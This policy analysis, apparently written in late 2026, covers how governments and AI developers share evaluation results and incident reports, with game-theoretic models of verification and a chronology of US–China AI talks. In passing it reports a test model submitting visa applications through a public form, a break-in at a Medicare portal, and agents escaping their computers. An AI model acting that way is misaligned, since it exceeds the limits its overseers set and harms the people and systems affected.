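No federal law requires an American developer to show the government a model before release, so CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs, so the agreements covered all five companies that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts as major frontier laboratories. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations.

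The announcement mentions no foreign partner. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI would probably need the developer's consent before giving detailed results to another government.

Britain's institute also depends on voluntary agreements, mostly with companies in another country. In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing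 Trump Policy*). When asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A state in Britain's position should promise its partners only the results it obtains. If it promised results for every leading model, a US government decision could put it in breach.

### The White House's order, accord and directive

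In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gives the security agencies a larger role in testing. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners, on terms that include nondisclosure. The order does not mention sharing anything with foreign governments.

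The White House finished the detailed framework in August but kept it private. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and that outsiders couldn't tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access. Allies therefore don't know what they can ask for.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies do not have to give any of the resulting reports to the government. They have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December and to aim for a first board review by the end of January, CNA reported. An auditor's findings would be useful to a foreign partner, but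 the government would first have to persuade the companies to hand them over.

The administration went further in October, when a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. According to Aydogan (2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), the task force called reporting mandatory but named no penalty. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around models' safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has until mid-February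 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union has the strongest reporting law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models. A voluntary code of practice details these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the European market. They also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline depends on the harm and is shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

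The Act also covers sharing information with foreign regulators, more explicitly than most other AI laws. Article 78 allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an arrangement with the regulator's country guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more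 likely, so the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified.

State officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Foreign governments aren't on the list.

| Route | What the government gets | Whether it may go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to models before and after release | No published rule; probably with the developer's consent |
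| British institute's agreements | Early access to some models | Britain has shared results with the US; the developer's terms matter |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking ability | Order silent; nondisclosure terms may prevent it |
| White House accord | Nothing unless a company volunteers it | Nothing to pass on by default |
| October directive | Incident reports | No published rule |
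| EU AI Act and code | Risk reports and incident reports | Yes, to regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
| SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports can reach Washington, but the law names no foreign recipient |

The US government has early access to more of the leading models than any other government, but it has published no clear rule for sharing what it finds. It could remove much of the doubt by asking developers to agree in advance which findings it may share with which partners. Getting agreement during an emergency would take longer and give the company's lawyers more reason to refuse.

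### What companies tell each other

Developers have had their own exchange since March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participants. The agreement covers three categories:

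- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, such as prompts that get around their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting attacks, so a company can share a prompt that defeats its safeguards without allowing competitors to use it in marketing.

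The Forum says members have exchanged security flaws, collections of such prompts and better safety protocols, and have made "concrete" improvements as a result. They have also used the exchange to develop resources for handling dual-use questions about hacking and biology (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). But the Forum doesn't say how many items members shared or how many flaws they fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most serious findings or only the easy ones. It plans to bring in other frontier developers and explore exchanges with governments.

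The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling a colleague about a flaw triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. It also wants incident deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in long ones. A rule that at first requires only the facts already known, as the nuclear convention does, would address most of the concern without delaying the warning.

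### One office to receive reports

Reports are of little use if they go to an agency that can't act on them. Under a 2024 proposal for the US, Congress would make one office the coordinator for dual-use capabilities. Developers, independent researchers and government testers would send the office evidence of such capabilities, such as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The office would judge which reports mattered and pass those to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. If the model was still unreleased, defenders might use it to find and repair flaws in power stations before attackers had a similar model. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw tell the people who can fix it before telling the public.

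The proposal would build on a reporting duty in President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A central office's files would also attract foreign spies, and a vague definition of "dual-use" could overwhelm the office with trivial reports. Still, the office would give foreign governments a single place to request information. It would need explicit authority to release information abroad, because the proposal was designed mainly for domestic defenders.

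Neither leading AI power has such an office with clear authority over the whole field. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the bodies that understand models best usually can't give orders, and those with authority lack specialists. CAISI has the deepest testing expertise in the US government but doesn't control model releases. The NSA has more influence but is an intelligence agency, making it an awkward first partner for Beijing. The Energy Department has tested models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

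In China, the Cyberspace Administration vets generative AI services before launch. Other ministries handle industrial policy, policing, intelligence and economic planning. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct any of them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the nearest counterpart to CAISI, is a network of institutions. It does no testing itself, but several of its members do.

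Asia Society made this assessment before the Super Intelligence Force began work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now chairs the task force, and one official has been assigned to build a reporting system. These steps bring the United States closer to having a single point of contact. But the task force isn't yet permanent, and there is no public evidence that it can answer a Chinese request.

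### Why an unchecked report can be empty

A government that admits an embarrassing accident is fairly believable, because it has little reason to invent one. Reassurance is much less believable. A state without a model that can break into foreign networks would deny having one, but so would a state that had one and wanted its rival to relax, which means the rival learns nothing from the denial.

Scores have a similar problem. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a recipient who must act on the sender's report. Suppose the fact is a model's score on a hacking test, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the sender wants the recipient's estimate to be ten points too low. If the recipient believed the reports, a sender with a score of 72 would report 62. The recipient would learn to add ten points, the sender would lower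 its reports further, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

In this example, the most informative report that the recipient can believe has only two possible messages, "below 70" and "above 70". The recipient estimates 35 after the first and 85 after the second. A sender whose true score is 70 wants an estimate of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Senders with any other score do better by sending the true message. If the sender wants to mislead by five points, the report can have three possible messages. If it wants to mislead by 25 points or more, no message carries any information.

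Rivals who exchange unverified raw scores may therefore learn no more than they would from broad bands. The model leaves out reputation, which can keep a sender honest if the two sides expect to deal with each other for years.

A check can make exact reports worth having if it catches lies often enough that the sender can expect to lose more than it gains by lying. If the sender gains 1 unit from an undetected lie and loses 4 from a detected one, lying leaves it worse off on average once the check catches more than one lie in five. If it loses only 1 unit when caught, because the partner has no good way to respond, the check has to catch more than half.

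### Ways to check

The simplest check is for the recipient to repeat a test by running the same questions on the same model and comparing the scores. This works well for open-weight models, and for others if the developer grants access. It would expose an invented score, but the sender can still supply a weaker version of the model or conceal its best one.

In joint testing, the two governments agree on the method and run the test together or in parallel. Each can then see how the other tried to get the best performance from the model, so it's harder to report a low score by not trying hard. Each also learns something about the other's techniques, which rivals may not want to reveal.

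A staff exchange lets a partner see how an institute reaches its conclusions, including which tests it dropped and which results it doubted. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to explore such exchanges. But a visitor who works in an office for months will learn much more than the agreement requires, and companies may stop talking freely in front of a foreign official. Exchanges therefore suit close allies better than rivals, who could instead send observers to a single test.

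A government can gather independent evidence without the sender's cooperation. It can examine the traces that incidents leave, and it can estimate computing power from chip sales or satellite images of data centers. Such evidence may show that a report is false, but it rarely shows what an unreleased model can do, and a state may be unwilling to reveal how it got the evidence.

The best way for a state to check a rival's report is usually to repeat a test of something the rival has agreed to show, and to back the result with evidence the state collected itself. With an ally, the state can start with joint testing, because errors in an ally's reports are more likely to be accidental than deliberate.

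### Getting the same result twice

Even two honest institutes can get different scores for the same model, because chance alone can move a score by several points on a test of 100 questions. If each institute asked 1,000 questions, their scores for a model that gets about 83% right would usually be within about three points of each other.

The AI institutes have run several joint exercises partly to find such problems. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages. The international network of institutes later tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards varied with the language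 and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated graders, which are models that mark other models' answers, also varied, so the same answer could pass or fail depending on the grader. The paper recommends translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for automated graders and clearer guidelines for human ones.

Agents are harder to test consistently because one different step early on can change every step after it. When the institutes turned to agents in 2025, they focused more on the testing method than on the scores.

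If rivals exchange threshold notices, their test results could differ by chance. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second institute that made ten attempts would see no success about 35% of the time. One government would then report that the model had crossed the threshold and the other would deny it, though neither was lying. With 30 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 4%. The parties should agree beforehand on the number of attempts, the model's settings and the grading method, and if their results differ, they should compare records before making accusations.

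### When a check exposes too much

Better access makes a report easier to believe, but it can endanger the state that grants it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, yet not so much that they threaten its security. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states reach no agreement, even when both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

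One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors even though Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons, as later became clear. Access to sensitive sites would have helped prove this, but it would also have shown the United States how he protected himself and his regime. He had reason to fear this, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

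The earlier figures show how the trade-off can block an AI agreement. Suppose a check has to catch at least 20% of lies. A visit to a developer's data centers would catch 30%, but it would also show the visitors how the developer guards its weights, which the host considers worse than having no agreement. A remote test would reveal almost nothing but catch only 10%. The host would therefore refuse the visit, and the recipient would have little reason to trust the remote test.

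A developer can prove that a model can carry out an attack by letting a foreign tester watch it do so on the developer's own computers. Proving that no such model exists is harder, because a state would have to open every large data center and explain what each one was running. Rival states should therefore expect checks to cover only disclosed models, and rely on their own intelligence services for the rest.

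Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers consider access to a model necessary for a meaningful safety test, while officials in Washington can easily see a request for it as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology. It would help if the requesting state asked for one named test of one model and offered the same in return.

New testing methods may ease the trade-off. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods hid the weights from a foreign tester and the test questions from the developer, each side would expose much less. The tester would still need proof that the model being tested was the one described in the report.

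## Bargaining between two states

A government that can check a partner's reports still has to persuade the partner to send them. Two states negotiating alone can fit the exchange to what each knows and fears, without waiting for a third government to agree. How much they disclose depends on what each gets in return, what each could find out alone, and what else is in the deal.

### Reciprocity, outside options and issue linkage

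Under a reciprocal agreement, each side gives information on condition that the other does too. Officials can use "reciprocity" to mean an item-for-item exchange or a fair balance across the whole relationship. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, meant something like balance in September, when he described reciprocity with the US as equal sovereignty, equal attention to each side's concerns and balanced cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants both countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and ways of detecting deepfakes. But she warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the US alone had defined, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports.

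An item-for-item exchange can still be unequal. The state that receives results for the world's best unreleased model learns a good deal about the leader's next product, while the leader may learn little it needs from results for a weaker model.

A state's outside option is what it can get or find out without an agreement. The US can already test Chinese open-weight models, so it has less reason to make concessions for China's results, while China has a harder time testing the best American models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, which helps organizations protect their systems against attacks that its Mythos model made possible. Anthropic's chief executive also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

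Issue linkage makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. A state that would lose from one exchange may accept it in return for compensation on the other matter. But a dispute over either matter can then end both agreements.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering exchanging incident data and capability data. A has the more advanced AI industry, so it has more to lose by disclosing capability data.

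| Exchange | A's benefit | A's cost | A's gain | B's benefit | B's cost | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Capability data | 3 | 5 | −2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Both states gain from exchanging incident data, but A refuses to exchange capability data because it would lose 2. B can respond by offering to exchange both kinds of data or neither. A would then gain 2 by accepting the package and nothing by refusing it.

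But A would rather have the incident exchange alone, which is worth 4 to it. It also knows that B would give up a gain of 1 by walking away. The linkage therefore works only if A believes B would walk away.

B could also offer A something else in return for the capability data, such as a tariff cut that lowers B's payoff by 3 and raises A's by 3. A would then end up with 5 and B with 3, so both would do better than with incident data alone. Any transfer between 2 and 5 would have this effect, because A loses 2 from the capability exchange and B gains 5.

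If B publishes the weights of its models, A can test them itself, so B's capability data is worth only 1 to A instead of 3. A's loss on that exchange grows to 4, its gain from the whole package falls to 0, and it has no reason to sign. B could still win A's agreement by compensating it, but that would take at least 4 of the 5 points B gains. B might do better to offer information that A can't get from the published weights, such as results for unreleased models. Such results can have value even when a country publishes most of its models. For example, the open version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was weaker at hacking than the original.

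The states could also exchange less detail. If they replaced scores with notices that a model has crossed a threshold, A's cost might fall from 5 to 1 and its benefit from 3 to 2. B's benefit might fall from 6 to 3, with its cost still 1. A would then gain 1 and B would gain 2 without any linkage. With the incident data included, A's total gain would be 5 and B's would be 3, the same as with the tariff cut. Negotiators should therefore find out whether simpler reports would give both states enough benefit before they bring trade into the talks.

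Real negotiators don't know these numbers, and each side has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose by sharing. Even within one government, the cyber agency and the commerce ministry can value the same report very differently.

### Whether an exchange can last

Even when both states gain from an exchange, each would gain more by receiving data without sending any. The prospect of future exchanges is usually what holds them to the bargain.

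Suppose A and B exchange data every quarter, and each stops for good once it notices that the other has sent nothing. Let p be the chance that an honest exchange continues from one quarter to the next. A state that gains g each quarter can expect a total of g/(1 − p). If it cheats, it gets one quarter's benefit without sending any data, and nothing afterward.

With incident data alone, B can expect 1/(1 − p) if it is honest and 4 if it cheats. Honesty pays only if p is above 75%. The same calculation gives these minimum values of p for the other cases:

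| Exchange | Honesty pays for A above | Honesty pays for B above |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | 33% | 75% |
| Incident and full capability data | 78% | 40% |
| Incident data and threshold notices | 38% | 57% |

The full package makes B more likely to comply, because B now has a lot to lose, but it makes A less likely to, because A gives up a lot each quarter for a small gain. The version with threshold notices is the most reliable of these, because neither state needs the chance of survival to be above 57% to comply. The figures assume that a state notices cheating within a quarter. Concealed incidents could take much longer to discover, which would make cheating more attractive.

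By the same arithmetic, linking the exchange to trade is risky. Suppose the exchange has a 90% chance of surviving each quarter, and a trade truce has an independent 80% chance. If the exchange ends whenever the truce does, its chance of surviving each quarter falls to 72%. That is too low to keep B honest about incident data alone or A honest about the full package, unless the truce itself gives them enough to lose. The exchange with threshold notices would still hold.

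### Geneva, May 2024

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that experts from both governments should discuss the risks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" exchange about how each side approached AI safety. The American delegation also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The statement mentions no exchange of data and no date for another meeting.

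The governments seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the talks as a specialized channel on security and technology, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. MacCarthy and Schonander think the delegations were mismatched. They say American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But the White House's list of participants also includes officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, though the foreign ministry led the delegation.

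*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the dialogue modest. The presidents' statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed in November 2024, and in 2026 Asia Society still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration. A government that expects the next election to end an exchange has less reason to send anything valuable now in the hope of getting something back later.

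### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Official talks resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

Some news aggregators reported this as a signed AI pact, dated to May or June, but the official texts don't support that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and Chinese promises on rare earths, but it doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to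 hold government talks on AI. He didn't mention a protocol or a signature.

The timing is also evidence against a pact in June. Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but in July officials were still planning a meeting for September. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions and had not decided which ministries to send.

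### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York, before Xi's visit to Washington. The US proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced that the two sides had "formalized" a dialogue and would meet again in Shenzhen in two months. He said only that "we want to open" the incident line. The two sides would later define shared protocols for uncontrollable agents and for criminals who seek cyber or biological weapons. Qazinform headlined its report *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, but by Bessent's account they had settled only the dialogue and its next meeting.

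By the end of the week, the presidents had agreed to the channel as well. The two governments published separate statements on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, and the Chinese text is in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
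|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

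The two texts differ little apart from the name. The American text treats the dialogue as already set up and would have allowed an earlier meeting. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing kept "AI" in its own text and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A later agreement should state that the two terms mean the same thing, or one side could claim that an ordinary system's failure was not an "SI incident".

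The similarities between the texts matter more than the differences. Both governments promised to exchange "views", which they can do without disclosing any test results. Neither text defines an incident, names a contact point or sets a deadline. Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a further limit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

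The Chinese text's paragraph on drugs offers a more encouraging precedent. It says that police in the two countries had recently worked together on several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects. Investigators could hardly have done this without exchanging information about particular people. The same agencies might be able to exchange such information on AI-assisted fraud long before the two governments are ready to compare models.

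### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent again distinguished between what the governments had agreed, which was to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, and what he hoped for. He also said the US expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

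Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and a plan to develop the wider relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US had not yet published its own account when the article appeared. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), citing the Chinese account, reports that the leaders also discussed telephone and online fraud.

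The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, and Trump said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump told an interviewer that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The reported outcomes did not include a definition of an incident, an opening date for the channel or an exchange of test results.

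| Meeting | What the governments agreed | What remained a proposal or an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold government talks on AI | A protocol on non-state actors |
| New York, 20 September | To hold a regular dialogue and meet again in Shenzhen | An incident line; shared protocols on specific threats |
| Washington, 23–25 September | The dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident and what a notice must contain |
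| Shenzhen, 19 November | More cooperation on AI; human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | The "joint guardrails"; an exchange of testing methods |

The leaders' next chance to settle the open questions is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though they will also have a crowded trade agenda there.

### What trade and chip controls did to the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reported that the new rules also cover overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the presidents still met and kept AI on the agenda.

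It may still have limited what they achieved, but the evidence for that is weak. Expectations were already low because the leaders would meet again in December. The trade talks were also slow, with no start date announced for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

Neither government has said that its AI promises depend on trade, but Bessent leads for the US on both subjects and the same summits cover them. This overlap has helped the AI talks because the two countries had to keep meeting to save their trade truce, and each meeting gave officials a deadline for their work on AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead also gives him more room to approve such discussions.

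The same connection makes the talks fragile. The truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An analyst at the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls. If Beijing responded by suspending the dialogue, the incident channel could close just as tension made a misunderstanding more likely. The two governments should agree in writing to keep the channel open during trade disputes, even if their other meetings stop.

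The US could in principle relax its chip controls in return for Chinese disclosures of capability data. But this would be a large concession for data that the US can partly collect itself, and it would help China train stronger models, which the controls are meant to prevent. MacCarthy and Schonander want chips kept out of the AI talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who also wants chips kept out and would tighten the controls further.

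### The American and British institutes

The US and China have never announced anything comparable to the cooperation between the US and the UK. The US and UK governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI institutes on 1 April 2024. It provided for a common approach to testing, at least one joint test of a publicly available model and possible staff exchanges. By the end of that year the institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

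In September 2025 the governments signed a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In its AI section, they promised that the institutes would work more closely on measuring what advanced models can do and would exchange staff. But the deal was to take effect alongside substantial progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 several news organizations reported that Washington had suspended it, partly because of disagreements unrelated to AI testing, over food standards and Britain's tax on large digital companies.

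The two countries still exchange information, whatever the deal's formal status now. The institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven months after the reported suspension, and Britain's cyber agency learned of the December cryptographic weaknesses from its American partner. Older, narrower arrangements between agencies seem to have continued while ministers argued about trade.

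The exchange can be threatened even without a trade dispute, as it was in September 2026 when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay giving models to the British institute. Britain has no developer of the same rank to turn to, so it has no good alternative if it loses access. Its bargaining strength is the quality of its testing, which benefits Washington only if the institute gets models early. British officials could offer to finish particular tests before an American release date, which would give US agencies a reason to keep the access open.

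This case involves two close allies with a long record of sharing intelligence, so it is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. Still, it suggests that governments should keep a useful technical exchange in its own document, with its own contacts and no clause that delays it until a trade agreement is reached.

### Whether the US and China should negotiate at all

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, think technical experts from both governments should meet regularly in the US–China AI Dialogue. They would share test methods, research and ways of reducing a few specific risks, including AI-assisted hacking, weapons misuse and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. The Dialogue would not be a negotiation, and neither side would make its contribution depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each president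 announced a restraint his country would have wanted anyway.

States have good reason to share some information unconditionally. Suppose A loses 1 unit of value by explaining how to test whether an agent can escape from its computer. If B's developers use the method, fewer of their agents will break into A's networks, which might be worth 2 units to A. A would then gain 1 unit even if B sent nothing back. Waiting until B offers something of equal value would only leave A exposed to these break-ins for longer.

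A dialogue like this is also easier to begin because experts don't have to agree on what each item is worth, and legislators who oppose concessions to the other country have less to object to. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for practical work despite distrust in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander leave open the possibility of discussing "red lines" once gradual cooperation has built some trust.

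Other analysts want firmer commitments. McGuire would seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines for hacking, biological risks, military escalation and stolen models. These proposals are mostly about conduct, but the same reasoning applies to data. A state whose disclosure mainly helps a rival will want something in return, as A does in the example. The US and Russia exchanged detailed figures on their nuclear forces under New START because the treaty required both to supply them.

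Since 2024, little evidence has emerged that the Brookings proposal would work for sensitive data. In the Geneva talks, the two sides exchanged views without making concessions, and no exchange of test results is known to have followed. The talks are a weak test of the proposal, since the channel lapsed before it had much time to build trust and the delegations may have been badly matched. But waiting for trust is also risky, because an election or a chip dispute can end the dialogue first.

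Voluntary sharing also has a weakness when it comes to warnings, because if neither side has to report anything, each learns very little from the other's silence. A reciprocal duty makes silence somewhat more informative, since a state that is later found to have hidden an incident has broken a promise and can expect fewer reports in return. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves suggest that the two sides might commit to contacting each other about urgent events, which is already a mutual promise even if it isn't called a negotiation.

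The US and China should follow the Brookings approach for test methods and safety practices, and negotiate reciprocal duties for incident alerts and threshold notices. In Miami, each could name the office that will staff its end of the channel and agree to exchange the first notices by a fixed date, without attaching conditions on tariffs or chips. If one side sent nothing, the other could suspend its threshold notices but keep sending incident alerts, because it also benefits when its rival doesn't mistake an accident for an attack.

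## Agreements among many states

An incident alert between the United States and China would not warn Australia or Kenya, though a runaway AI agent could break into their systems just as easily. Each could negotiate separately with every government whose companies build frontier AI. But if every state made an agreement with every other, ten states would need 45 bilateral agreements and 29 states would need 406. One agreement on common terms could replace all of these, but it would also change how much each party is willing to share.

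### What more parties add and cost

Small states gain the most from common terms. A government with no frontier developer and no testing body has little to offer in bilateral negotiations, so it may never get a bilateral agreement. Under a common agreement, it receives the same warnings as every other member. In return, it might only have to staff a contact point and report what happens on its own territory.

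The terms tend to move toward what the most reluctant member will accept. Suppose nine states would send incident alerts within 24 hours and a tenth insists on 72. If the text needs everyone's consent, the deadline becomes 72 hours or the tenth state stays out. The more states take part in the negotiations, the more likely one of them will have such an objection.

Members can also receive reports without sending any. Suppose each of ten states can send a report that is worth 1 unit to each of the others, but the sender loses 3 units by sharing it. If all of them report, each gains 9 and loses 3, but a state that sends nothing still gains 9. In an agreement between two states, the other state can respond by withholding its own reports. In a group of ten, withholding them would also punish the eight members that had kept their promises. A large agreement therefore needs a rule for suspending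 only the member at fault. It should also require members with nothing to report to sign a statement saying so every quarter, so that a state hiding an incident has to make a false statement.

Leaks also become more likely as more states receive an item. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten recipients and 44% for 29. This formula assumes that leaks are independent, so that one recipient's leak doesn't affect the chance of another's. If all 29 governments used the same faulty software, a single intruder might get into all of them. Leaks would then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 44% if each recipient's chance were still 2%. But 2% may be too low, because a leak is harder to trace when many governments hold the item, and each may therefore take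 less care.

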